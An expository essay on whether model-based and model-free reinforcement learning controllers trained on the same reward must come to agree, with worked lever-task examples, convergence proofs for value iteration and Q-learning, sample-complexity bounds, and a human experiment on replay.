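# Whether controllers trained on one reward must come to agree

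## What are the two controllers, and when do they conflict?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, can learn from reward and punishment which actions to take. Computer scientists worked out much of its mathematics, which psychologists and neuroscientists now also use to describe animal learning. A controller is a process inside an agent that evaluates actions and recommends one, and there are two broad kinds. A model-based controller learns a model of the world, which tells it what each action leads to, and uses that model to plan ahead. A model-free controller keeps a running score for each action, built up from past reward, and looks up the score when it has to choose.

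One agent may have both controllers. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that mammals have a planning controller that depends on the prefrontal cortex and a score-keeping one that depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep beneath the cortex. They described both as "pursuing identical rational ends", namely as much reward as possible, but estimating that reward differently. Some earlier accounts of human choice had instead described such a pair as reason against impulse. Even with the same goal, the two controllers can reach different estimates and recommend different actions when the agent can take only one.

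### The lever and the magazine

Daw and colleagues use a standard example from animal laboratories. A hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a food magazine, and the rat enters the magazine to get it. In reinforcement learning, a state is a situation the agent can be in, and this task has four. The trial begins in S0. In S1 the pellet has dropped, in S2 the trial has ended without food, and in S3 the rat has the food. In S0 and S1 the rat can either press the lever or enter the magazine. Pressing in S0 leads to S1, and entering in S1 leads to S3. Entering in S0 or pressing in S1 leads to S2. Reward is a number that measures how good an event is, here 1 for reaching S3 and 0 for everything else. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the rat got there.

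A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we add up rewards that arrive at different times, usually after multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three interpretations of γ. The agent may care more about early reward, there may be a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the situation ends or changes, or γ may just be a technical device that makes learning less noisy.

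The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. When that policy always takes the best action available, Q has a recursive definition:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth what it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. Entering the magazine in S1 brings 1 and ends the trial, so its value is 1. Pressing the lever in S0 brings nothing at once but leads to S1, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The two wrong moves are worth 0. (The original model has no discounting, and both correct moves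 are worth 1 in it.)

### Two ways to value a lever press

The model-based controller gets 0.9 by doing this sum. From experience, it estimates T, what follows each action, and r, how much reward comes with it. In S0, the controller chains these estimates together: pressing leads to the pellet, entering then leads to food, and food is worth 1. If the lever jammed on one press in five and a jam ended the trial, the controller would set the probability that pressing leads to the pellet at 0.8 instead of 1, and get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One successful trial can be enough for this kind of planner if it assumes that what it has seen always happens. The planner in Daw and colleagues' simulations instead starts with all transitions equally likely and shifts its estimates as rewards accumulate.

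Planning can take a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with their length. With two actions to choose from at every step, there are four possible sequences of two actions but more than a million sequences of twenty. Jensen compared the two methods in a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The planner needed fewer attempts to learn a good route but far more computing time per attempt.

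The model-free controller does none of this work. It stores one number for each action in each state, the cached value, and corrects it after each step. The correction starts from the prediction error, δ, which is the gap between what the agent has just found and what the stored number predicted:

δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The controller then adds α × δ to the stored Q(s, a), where the step size α is between 0 and 1. This version of the rule is Q-learning. It uses the stored value of the next state to estimate the reward still to come, so it can update before the trial ends. This shortcut requires little computation but makes learning slow.

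In this example, α = 0.5 and all stored values start at 0. On the first trial, the rat happens to press and then enter. The press brings no reward and the stored values in S1 are still 0, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the value of pressing stays at 0. The entry brings food, so δ = 1 − 0 = 1 and the value of entering in S1 rises to 0.5. On the second trial, δ at the press is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of pressing rises to 0.225. The value of entering then rises to 0.75. On the third trial, δ at the press is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45, which raises the value of pressing to 0.45, half of what the planner could have computed after the first pellet.

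In these numbers, the error first appears at the food and then one step earlier, at the press. Neuroscientists became interested in the rule largely because of this backward movement. According to Jensen, Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain similarly shifts from a reward to the signals that predict it. More recent work has challenged the simple interpretation of dopamine as a reward prediction error, but the theory remains well established.

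### Different numbers and different choices

After the third trial, the planner values pressing the lever at 0.9 and the cache values it at 0.45. This is a value disagreement, meaning that the controllers assign different numbers to the same action. But both value entering the magazine straight away at 0, so both rank pressing the lever first. A rat that always takes the top-ranked action would therefore behave the same way under either controller.

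A choice conflict occurs when the two controllers rank different actions first. A small change to the task produces one. Suppose the magazine always holds a crumb worth 0.4 at the start of the trial, and eating it ends the trial. After one experience of each route, the planner values the lever at 0.9 and the crumb at 0.4. The crumb's cached value rises by the same rule as before, from 0 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. It starts rising before the lever's cached value because the crumb's reward is immediate, while the lever's reward has to propagate back through S1.

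| Tries of each route | Cached value, lever first | Cached value, magazine first | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | magazine | lever |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.3 | magazine | lever |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | lever | lever |

The controllers recommend different actions for the first two rounds and the same action in the third, although their values still differ widely. The table assumes that the rat tries both routes equally often, whatever either controller recommends. A rat that always followed its highest cached value would keep choosing the crumb after tasting it once and would not press again.

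Differences in value can change behaviour even when both controllers rank the actions the same way. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the probability of taking an action is proportional to e^(β × Q), where β sets how consistently the agent chooses the higher-valued action. With β = 3 and no crumb in the magazine, a rat using the planner's values (0.9 against 0) would press first on about 94% of trials. A rat using the cached values after three trials (0.45 against 0) would do so on about 79%.

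Psychologists have designed experiments that make the two controllers conflict, in order to tell them apart in people. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes the most widely used design, the two-step task. A participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own usual planet on 70% of trips and to the other ship's planet on the rest. On the planet, the participant picks an alien that may give them treasure. The controllers conflict when a ship makes its rare trip and the participant finds treasure. A model-free controller credits the ship, because the reward followed that choice, and favors choosing it again. A model-based controller credits the planet and favors the other ship, which goes there more often. People's choices show a mixture of both patterns. The chances of finding treasure change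 slowly throughout the task, so participants never finish learning them.

In the crumb example, by contrast, nothing drifts, and the conflict went away with practice. A transient conflict is one that further learning under the same conditions would remove. There is a serious case that every conflict between the two controllers is transient, because the same reward trains both. Q-learning provably converges on the best policy if the agent keeps sampling every action in every state indefinitely and corrects its values in small enough steps. A planner with an accurate model computes the values of that same policy by a different method.

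### Two systems in brains and in machines

All of this assumes that there are two controllers. For brains that is a modelling assumption, and Daw and colleagues call the strict separation in their model a simplifying approximation, since the brain areas involved are densely connected. Their best evidence for the separation comes from lesions. The usual test is whether a rat keeps pressing a lever after the food it earns has lost its appeal. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stop pressing, as planners would, even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes briefly trained rats keep pressing, as score-keepers would. It is hard to see how one undivided process could fail in both ways. But separable parts need not be two complete systems, and Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, treat model-based and model-free control as two ends of a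 spectrum of methods.

Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that neither method is a basic unit of the mind. Both need one process that sorts experience into states and another that assigns a value to a reward, such as a slice of apple, and the two methods may well share these processes. Behaviour is also a poor guide to which method produced it. A planner that searches with an outdated model can look habitual, and a score-keeper with a good memory or a clever way of describing states can look like a planner.

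Later findings have mostly added to the doubt. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six tasks that psychologists use to measure habit and found no sign of a common process behind them, with most correlations near zero or negative. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. A fast working-memory process and a slower habit-like one together explained their learning best, and neither worked like a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Eckstein, Summerfield, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the usual assumption that a handful of running totals can summarise past reward and drive choice. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports a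 second dopamine signal in mice that strengthens whatever action the animal repeats in response to a sound, regardless of value, though it supports reward-guided learning only together with the ordinary reward signal. If part of what looks like model-free control in animals stores no value, that part has nothing that could converge to the planner's values, and a proof about cached values does not cover it.

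Programmers can build the division into an artificial agent by writing the model and the cached values as separate components, but they rarely let the two compete without sharing information. Jensen describes Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991, in which the agent learns a model and uses it between actions to generate imagined experience for the model-free update. In the lever task, such an agent could repeatedly replay the press and the entry that followed after its first pellet, bringing the cached value of pressing arbitrarily close to 0.9 before it touched the lever again. Something similar may happen in people. Dolan and Dayan discuss an experiment in which participants chose as if a model-based system had trained a model-free one.

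The cache can also help the planner. Many programs search only a few steps ahead and use cached values for everything beyond. After the first trial, a planner in S0 that searched one step ahead would reach S1, use its cached value of 0.5, and value the press at 0.45 instead of 0.9. The estimate would be half the correct value, even with an accurate model of the press, because the cached value of S1 was wrong.

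## Why should their values agree in an unchanging environment?

With enough practice in the lever task, the planner and the cache both value the press at 0.9. The two methods also come to agree in any task with a finite number of states and actions, as long as the task stays the same and a few other conditions hold. The proof shows that such a task has exactly one correct table of action values, and that planning on a learned model and Q-learning both approach it. Their estimates therefore approach each other.

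### One equation with one solution

The recursive definition of Q is known as the Bellman optimality equation. Q appears on both sides because the value of an action depends on the values of the actions that can follow. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, admit that this might look circular, but the equation is well defined. We can see why by treating its right-hand side as a procedure for improving guesses, which takes any table of guessed values and returns a new one. A table that the procedure returns unchanged is a solution.

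In the lever task, suppose two tables start with bad guesses, one filled with 0s and the other with 10s. After one round, both have the correct value of 1 for entering the magazine in S1, because food follows at once and the trial ends. The value of pressing in S0 still depends on the old guesses for S1, so it is 0.9 × 0 = 0 in one table and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the other. The largest gap between the tables has fallen from 10 to 9. After a second round, both have 0.9 for pressing, and the gap is gone.

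In longer tasks the gap takes more rounds to close, but every round shrinks it to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose that no entry in one table differs from the same entry in the other by more than d. Then the highest entries in any state also differ by at most d. The procedure averages these highest entries over the possible next states, using the same probabilities for both tables, so the averages also differ by at most d. It then multiplies each average by γ and adds the immediate reward, which is the same for both tables, so the new tables differ by at most γ × d. Mathematicians call a procedure with this property a contraction.

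Because each round is a contraction, the equation has at most one solution. If two tables both solved it, a round would leave each of them unchanged, so the gap between them would still be d. But the round must also cut the gap to γ × d or less. With γ below 1, both can be true only if d is 0, so the tables are the same. The table of the best achievable values, usually written Q*, solves the equation, so it is the only solution. Watkins and Dayan point out that Q* is unique even when there is more than one optimal policy because several actions tie for best.

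The contraction also lets a planner compute Q* by starting from any table and repeating the procedure, a method called value iteration. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the largest error after k rounds is at most γ^k times the largest initial error. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds reduce it to at most about half a percent of its initial size.

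Without discounting, γ is 1 and the argument as it stands fails. Daw and colleagues' original lever model has no discounting, but its trials always end, and Watkins and Dayan show that this is enough for the conclusion to hold. If the agent is certain to reach a final state whatever it does, rewards far in the future hardly count, because the agent will probably have stopped before collecting them.

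### From a learned model to correct values

A planner that knew the true transition probabilities and rewards could compute Q* without more experience, but a learning planner has only estimates. The simplest way to estimate a transition probability is to use its observed frequency. If 10 presses have produced 7 pellets, the planner estimates the probability of a pellet as 0.7. It estimates rewards by averaging those received so far. By the law of large numbers, these estimates approach the true values as the number of tries grows. If the planner starts with some other assumption, such as equally likely transitions, its estimates also approach the true values, because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed starting assumption.

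The planner then solves the Bellman equation for its estimated model. That equation is a contraction as well, so it also has exactly one solution, and the remaining question is how far this solution can be from Q*. Let e be the largest error that the model would cause in a single round, if the planner had the correct values of all the next states and only the model was wrong. Let D be the largest difference between the planner's solution and Q*. The planner's values for the next states may themselves be wrong by up to D, and this error carries over with a discount. So D is at most e + γ × D, which rearranges to:

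D ≤ e / (1 − γ)

As e goes to 0, so does D. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so small errors in a model can become much larger errors in value when the agent looks far ahead. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a model overstates every reward by 0.01 in a task that never ends, the error in value is 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + ... = 0.1, ten times the error in the model. Chen and colleagues prove this bound for models that are wrong only about rewards.

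Errors stay smaller in the lever task because they have little time to build up. If the lever jams on one press in five, the true value of pressing is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A planner that has seen 7 pellets in 10 presses gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, 0.09 too low. After a thousand presses, its estimate of the probability of a pellet would usually be within 0.03 of the true 0.8, and its value for the press within 0.03 of 0.72.

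The model does not have to be right in every detail for this to work. The equation uses transition probabilities only to average the values of the next states, so errors that leave the average unchanged do no harm. If a lever sends the rat to one of a thousand equally good rooms, a planner that has seen only twenty of them will have most of the probabilities wrong but still value the lever correctly. Kearns and Singh, in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, found that a planner can derive a nearly optimal policy from a model that is a terrible approximation to the true transition probabilities.

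The planner needs experience of each action. It has no frequencies for an action it has never tried, and if it visits a state only ten times, its estimates there stay rough because they rest on ten tries.

### How the cache gets there without a model

Q-learning never estimates a probability, so it is less obvious that it should find the same table. Watkins had outlined a proof in 1989, and he and Dayan published it in full in 1992. Their theorem is for bounded rewards, meaning that no single reward can exceed some fixed size, and step sizes between 0 and 1. If α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on are the step sizes that the controller uses on successive tries of one action in one state, they must satisfy two conditions:

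α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

When this holds for every action in every state, all the cached values converge to Q* with probability 1. (The exceptions are freak histories, such as a faulty lever that happens never to jam in an infinite number of presses.)

Each correction has a target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), that comes from a single experience and can be far off. Once the cache holds the learned value of entering in S1, a press of the faulty lever gives a target of 0.9 when the pellet drops and 0 when the lever jams. Four targets in five are 0.9, so the average is 0.72, which equals the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Q-learning therefore carries out the contraction in small, noisy steps that are correct on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its proof on this idea. The average step shrinks the error as in value iteration,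 and the conditions on the step sizes control the noise.

The first condition keeps the steps from shrinking too fast. Suppose the step size for entering the magazine in S1 was 1/2 on the first try, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. These step sizes add up to only 1. The stored value would start at 0 and climb towards the correct value of 1, but it would never get past about 0.71, however many pellets the rat ate, because the steps would become too small to cover the remaining distance.

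The second condition makes the step sizes shrink fast enough for the noise to die away. With α fixed at 0.5, each jam of the faulty lever halves the stored value of pressing. One jam would cut it from 0.72 to 0.36, below the 0.4 that the crumb in the magazine was worth, while a planner with a good model would still rank the lever first. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the stored value is the average of all targets so far, so a single jam matters less and less. These step sizes meet both conditions, since their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Nothing is random in the original lever task, so a fixed α of 0.5 brings the stored value of pressing arbitrarily close to 0.9.

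The theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first condition already implies this, because no step size exceeds 1 and finitely many such steps cannot add up to infinity. A common way to keep trying everything is to pick a random action occasionally and the highest-valued one otherwise, but this can fail if the agent can get stuck in part of the environment. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) deals with tasks that restart only when the agent reaches a final state. An agent that entered a closed loop of other states would stay there forever, and its values for everything outside the loop would stop improving. Watkins and Dayan accept that requiring infinitely many tries may seem a strong condition, but argue that when outcomes are random, no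 method could be guaranteed to find the best policy under a weaker one.

Their own proof takes a different route, which shows how close the cache is to a planner. It turns experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size α from one step of experience. The newest card is on top, and a card at the bottom holds the starting values. To press the lever in S0, the player searches down from the top for a card that records a press in S0, discards the cards above it, and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and plays on with only the cards underneath. On tails, the player discards this card too and looks for an older one. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value, and the game ends.

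In this game, the best achievable value of an action equals its cached value. After two trials of the lever task with α = 0.5, the deck holds a press, an entry with food, another press and another entry with food. A player who presses in S0 has a one-half chance of using the newer press card, and then a one-half chance of using the one food card beneath it. The older press card has no food card beneath it, so it adds nothing. With one step of discounting, pressing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, the same as its cached value after two trials.

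The proof needs the step-size conditions to show that the game's odds approach those of the real task as the deck grows. The chance of falling to the oldest cards within any given number of moves also goes to 0, so the starting values stop mattering. The best values in the game, which are the cached values, therefore approach Q*. Watkins and Dayan conclude that there is "more of a continuum" than a dichotomy between Q-learning and planning on a learned model. If the agent puts used cards back in the deck and replays them without limit, its cached values become those a planner would compute from the same experience. Dyna, which trains its cache on imagined experience, works between these extremes.

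### Why the choices agree first

Write Q_MB for the planner's value of an action and Q_MF for its cached value. The gap between them can be no larger than the sum of their distances from the correct value:

|Q_MB − Q_MF| ≤ |Q_MB − Q*| + |Q_MF − Q*|

Both terms on the right go to 0, so the value disagreement does too. The proof does not show how quickly this happens, and the disagreement may never reach exactly 0. In the lever task, the planner's value can reach 0.9 exactly, while the cached value only approaches it.

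A choice conflict ends sooner than a disagreement about values. The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Suppose that every estimate in both controllers is within ε of the correct value, and that the action gap in some state is more than 2ε. At worst, a controller underrates the best action by ε and overrates the next best by ε, which shrinks the gap by 2ε, so both controllers still rank the best action first. Since the errors eventually fall below half of any nonzero gap and stay there, the conflict ends after a finite time. With finitely many states, there is a smallest nonzero gap, and once the errors are below half of it, the controllers agree in every state that has a single best action.

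In the version of the task with a crumb, the lever is worth 0.9 and the crumb 0.4, a gap of 0.5, so errors below 0.25 guarantee agreement. After five tries of each route, the cached value of the lever is about 0.73, an error of 0.17, and the crumb's value is even closer to the truth, so the guarantee applies from then on. The two controllers already agreed after the third try, when the cached value of the lever was still 0.45 too low, because the cached values of both actions were too low. The guarantee gives a point by which conflict must have stopped, but it often stops earlier.

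When two actions tie for best, there is no gap and no such point. If the crumb were worth exactly 0.9, its cached value would stay ahead of the lever's after any number of tries, because its reward arrives sooner, while the planner would rank them equal. With the faulty lever and a crumb worth 0.72, chance runs of jams could keep changing which action ranks higher in both controllers. But the agent loses nothing when the controllers disagree about equally good actions, and its loss from a near tie is limited. It follows from Kearns and Singh's analysis that an agent that always follows values within ε of the truth loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.005, that is at most 0.1.

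In the model of Daw and colleagues, two controllers can rank the actions the same way and still choose them with different probabilities. Those probabilities become equal only as the controllers' values do.

### What the proof assumes

The argument rests on seven premises:

| Premise | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| A fixed world, whose rewards and transition probabilities never change | Gives both controllers one table, Q*, to approach |
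| A state that contains all relevant information, so that earlier history makes no difference to what follows | Lets a single number per state and action sum up the future |
| A separate entry for every state and action | Lets the agent correct one estimate without disturbing another |
| Endless trying of every action in every state | Keeps improving the planner's frequencies and the cached values |
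| Suitable step sizes | Let the cached values reach Q* and settle there |
| Exact planning | Leaves errors in the learned model as the planner's only errors |
| The same discount factor and target policy | Makes both controllers solve the same equation |

The target policy is the policy whose values a controller is learning, here the best one available. It need not be the policy the agent follows while learning. Singh and colleagues describe Q-learning as off-policy, meaning it can update its values using actions other than those the agent takes. The max in its target uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent is about to try a different one. So the agent can explore in almost any way without changing the table that Q-learning approaches.

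Even the model of Daw and colleagues does not satisfy the whole list. Both of its controllers assume that the task might change and gradually discount old evidence, so their estimates can level off well short of the true payoff. Each step of its planner's search also adds computational noise.

A shared reward is not enough to replace these premises. In the proof, the values agree because the controllers share a solution, and the reward is only one part of the equation that determines it. The controllers do not need to share their experience. A planner in one cage and a cache in another would approach the same values if both cages held the same task and satisfied the premises, even if neither controller received a reward that the other earned.

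However, two controllers in the same animal can learn from the same pellets and still disagree. Suppose that the planner uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the cache uses 0.3. After unlimited practice, the planner values the lever at 0.9 and the cache values it at 0.3, while both value the crumb at 0.4. Each controller has solved its own equation correctly, so more training will not make their values agree.

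A difference in target policy can also keep the values from agreeing. Suppose that the rat presses the lever again by mistake on one in ten visits to S1, and that its cache uses an on-policy method, which learns the value of the rat's actual behavior, including its mistakes. The cached value of the first press then approaches 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a planner that assumes the best action will follow still gets 0.9. With a crumb worth 0.85 in the magazine, the planner would recommend the lever and the cache the crumb for as long as the rat kept making the mistake.

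## How long can the disagreement last?

When all the premises of the proof hold, the two controllers must eventually agree, but the proof doesn't limit how long this takes. They may agree after three tries, as in the crumb task, or only after more tries than any agent could make. The number of tries depends on how fast each method's errors shrink with experience.

### How much experience each method needs

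Kearns and Singh derived the first bounds of this kind for both methods in 1998. They assumed an idealised form of sampling, in which the agent tries every action in every state once, then repeats the process. A rat could not do this, because it cannot jump between states at will. But the assumption gives both methods equally good experience, so any difference in the results comes from the methods.

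Suppose the task has N states, and we want a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner needs a number of rounds on the order of

(1/ε²) × (log(N/δ) + log log(1/ε))

and Q-learning needs about log(1/ε) times as many. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is only about 4.6. Kearns and Singh concluded that neither method has a significant advantage in general.

Because of the factor 1/ε², halving the error takes about four times as much experience. A choice conflict is sure to end only once all errors are below half the action gap, so if the gap is ten times smaller, the conflict can take about a hundred times as much experience to settle.

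Kearns and Singh treated γ as fixed, so the formula leaves it out, but later work includes it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that Q-learning needs about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) tries of each action in each state, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a planner, Chen and colleagues give about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) and prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The Q-learning figure is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100. Getting within 1 of the true values (ε = 1) would take on the order of a million tries of each action in each state for the planner and a hundred million for the cache.

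These are worst-case figures, and an easy task like the lever takes only a few tries. But even a small, simple task can require the worst-case number of rounds. Li and colleagues constructed one with four states and two actions in which Q-learning needs about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds.

The extra factor comes from the max in the Q-learning target. In tasks with only one action per state, where the max has no effect, Li and colleagues found that the cache needs only about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) tries. With two or more actions, the update uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and the cached value of each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. The extra 0.05, after discounting, raises the estimated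 value of every action that leads to this state, and then of the actions before those.

The slower rate applies to plain Q-learning, not to every method that stores values. Li and colleagues cite a modified version by Martin Wainwright that matches the planner's rate when ε is below 1. Chen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether model-free methods can match planners at every level of accuracy while keeping their main advantage, lower memory use.

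### A loop that pays nothing

All these bounds for Q-learning assume well-chosen step sizes. Poorly chosen ones can matter far more than the factor of 100, even if they satisfy both conditions for convergence. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour showed this in 2003 with an example that has one state and one action. The action gives no reward and leads back to the same state. Its correct value is 0, but its cached value starts at 1.

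Each visit changes the cached value as follows:

Q_new = (1 − α) × Q_old + α × (0 + γ × Q_old) = (1 − α × (1 − γ)) × Q_old

With a step size of 1/t on visit t, the value after n visits is

Q = (1 − (1 − γ)/1) × (1 − (1 − γ)/2) × … × (1 − (1 − γ)/n)

For small x, 1 − x is close to e^(−x), so the product is roughly e raised to the power −(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The sum in brackets grows like the natural logarithm of n, so the cached value falls roughly as n^(−(1 − γ)).

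For γ = 0.9, the value falls as n^(−0.1), so the number of visits n has to grow about a thousandfold for the value to halve. It is still about 0.47 after a thousand visits and 0.23 after a million. The decline is this slow because a step size of 1/t makes the cached value the average of all targets so far, including the early ones, which were calculated from the wrong starting value.

We can turn this into a choice conflict by adding an exit that pays 0.1 and ends the trial. After seeing each action once, the planner has everything it needs. The exit is worth 0.1, and going round the loop once before leaving is worth γ × 0.1, or 0.09 for γ = 0.9. It recommends the exit. The cache also learns the exit's value from one try, because the first step size is 1, but it ranks the loop first until the loop's cached value falls below 0.1. Until then the loop's value is the highest in the state, so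 the same calculation applies. Solving n^(−0.1) = 0.1 gives n = 10^10. At one visit per second, that would take more than 300 years. For γ = 0.99, the answer is 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (The exact product falls slightly faster than the approximation and reaches 0.1 after about half as many visits.)

One extra trip round the loop reduces the agent's return by only 0.01, from 0.1 to 0.09. But an agent that always followed the cache would keep going round and get nothing for as long as the conflict lasted.

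The number of visits needed depends on the step size. With α fixed at 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each visit removes 1% of the cached value, which falls from 1 to 0.1 after about 230 visits. Li and colleagues also analyse a step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) on visit t. In this example, the cached value after n visits is then 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), which reaches 0.1 after 90 visits. The table assumes that the cached value of the exit is already correct.

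| Step size on visit t | Visits until the conflict ends, γ = 0.9 | Visits until the conflict ends, γ = 0.99 | Meets both convergence conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | about 10^10 | about 10^100 | yes |
| 0.1 | about 230 | about 2,300 | no |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | about 90 | about 900 | yes |

The fixed step size breaks the second condition, but this doesn't matter here because nothing in the loop is random. The two rules that meet both conditions are the fastest and the slowest in the table, so a guarantee that a cache will converge is almost no help in predicting when it will.

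The high starting value also prolongs the disagreement. If the loop's cached value had started at 0, the exit would have ranked first in the cache after being tried once. But learning can also be slow when values start at 0. If the loop were the only action and gave a reward of 1 on every visit, its correct value for γ = 0.9 would be 10. With step sizes of 1/t, a cached value that started at 0 would need about 10^10 visits to exceed 9.

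### Rarely visited states

The figures so far are counts of visits to a single state, but a real agent moves through many states and reaches some far less often than others. Chen and colleagues bound the total number of steps that Q-learning needs when the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns. When the required accuracy is high, this bound is proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps on which the agent takes its rarest action in its rarest state. If that share is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger. Kearns and Singh found that rare actions in rare states also slow the planner down.

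Suppose the rat is sometimes put in a separate room with its own lever and magazine, which holds a crumb. In the original task, the conflict ended once the rat had tried each route three times, which takes six trials. If the rat enters this room on only one trial in a thousand, the same conflict lasts for about 6,000 trials. Meanwhile, the controllers could agree on the other 99.9% of trials, so an observer who measured only how often they agreed might conclude that the conflict was over.

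Even when both controllers have little experience of a rare state, they can make different mistakes there because they use that experience differently. Suppose the rat walks through a corridor of ten rooms and finds food at the end. After one walk, the planner can work out a value for every room. The cache, which updates one step at a time, learns only about the tenth room on the first walk. On the second walk it learns about the ninth, and the first room keeps its starting value until the tenth walk. If the rat enters the corridor once in a thousand trials, the cache needs about 10,000 trials to update the first room.

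Kearns and Singh suggest a way to get a useful guarantee despite rare states. We leave out every action that the agent takes less often than some threshold, and apply the bound to the task that remains. As the agent gains experience, we can lower the threshold and bring more of the task back in. Agreement would then start in common situations and spread to rare ones.

### Training the cache without new experience

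With Sutton's Dyna architecture, the agent can update the cache between walks down the corridor by replaying single steps, using its model to predict what each one leads to. After one real walk, ten such replays, starting with the last room and working backwards, would carry some of the food's value to the first room.

With replay, the cache needs less real experience, but it still has to make the updates. In the loop task with a fixed step size of 0.1, one real try of each action and a few hundred replays are enough to end the conflict. With step sizes of 1/t, a computer making a million updates per second would need nearly three hours for γ = 0.9, and no computer could finish for γ = 0.99.

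The resulting agreement is also only as accurate as the model. After 7 pellets in 10 presses of the faulty lever, enough replay would bring the cached value to the planner's 0.63, which is 0.09 too low.

### An experiment on replay in people

In 2014, Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether people's planning system trains their model-free system in this way. Students chose between two pictures, A and B, on a black screen. A led to a green screen and B to a blue one, each with two more pictures to choose from. The experiment had four phases:

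1. Participants made 20 choices on the black screen without reward, to learn which screen each picture led to.
2. They made 20 more choices there for money. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent.
3. They started directly on the green or blue screen and made 30 choices. The green screen paid 1 or 2 cents, and the blue screen 10 or 25.
4. They went back to the black screen for 10 choices, without seeing what they earned.

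Over two steps, B can now bring 1 + 25 = 26 cents and A at most 2 + 2 = 4. But participants never experienced B and the 25-cent reward in the same run, so a cache that learned only from real steps would still favour A. A planner should also favour A, because the last phase paid only for the choice on the black screen, where A was still worth 2 cents and B 1 cent. But if the planning system replayed the path from B to the blue screen during the third phase, the cached value of B would rise, and participants would start to choose it.

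The researchers measured how much more often participants chose B in the last phase than in the second. In some groups, participants also had to count high-pitched tones, which was meant to leave them less capacity for replay or planning. Experiment 1 had 119 participants, Experiment 2 had 172 and Experiment 3 had 106. Experiment 4 had two versions, with 40 and 92 participants.

| Experiment | Group | Chose B, second phase | Chose B, last phase | Change in points |
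|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No tones | 12% | 56% | 44 |
| 1 | Tones in third phase | 11% | 41% | 30 |
| 2 | 30 third-phase trials, no tones | 12% | 53% | 41 |
| 2 | 30 third-phase trials, tones | 13% | 33% | 20 |
| 2 | 50 third-phase trials, no tones | 11% | 45% | 34 |
| 2 | 50 third-phase trials, tones | 10% | 54% | 44 |
| 3 | Tones in third phase, no rest | 12% | 40% | 28 |
| 3 | Tones in third phase, then rest | 11% | 54% | 43 |
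| 4A | No tones | 17% | 55% | 38 |
| 4A | Tones in last phase | 12% | 46% | 34 |
| 4B | No tones | 10% | 46% | 36 |
| 4B | Tones in last phase | 8% | 48% | 40 |

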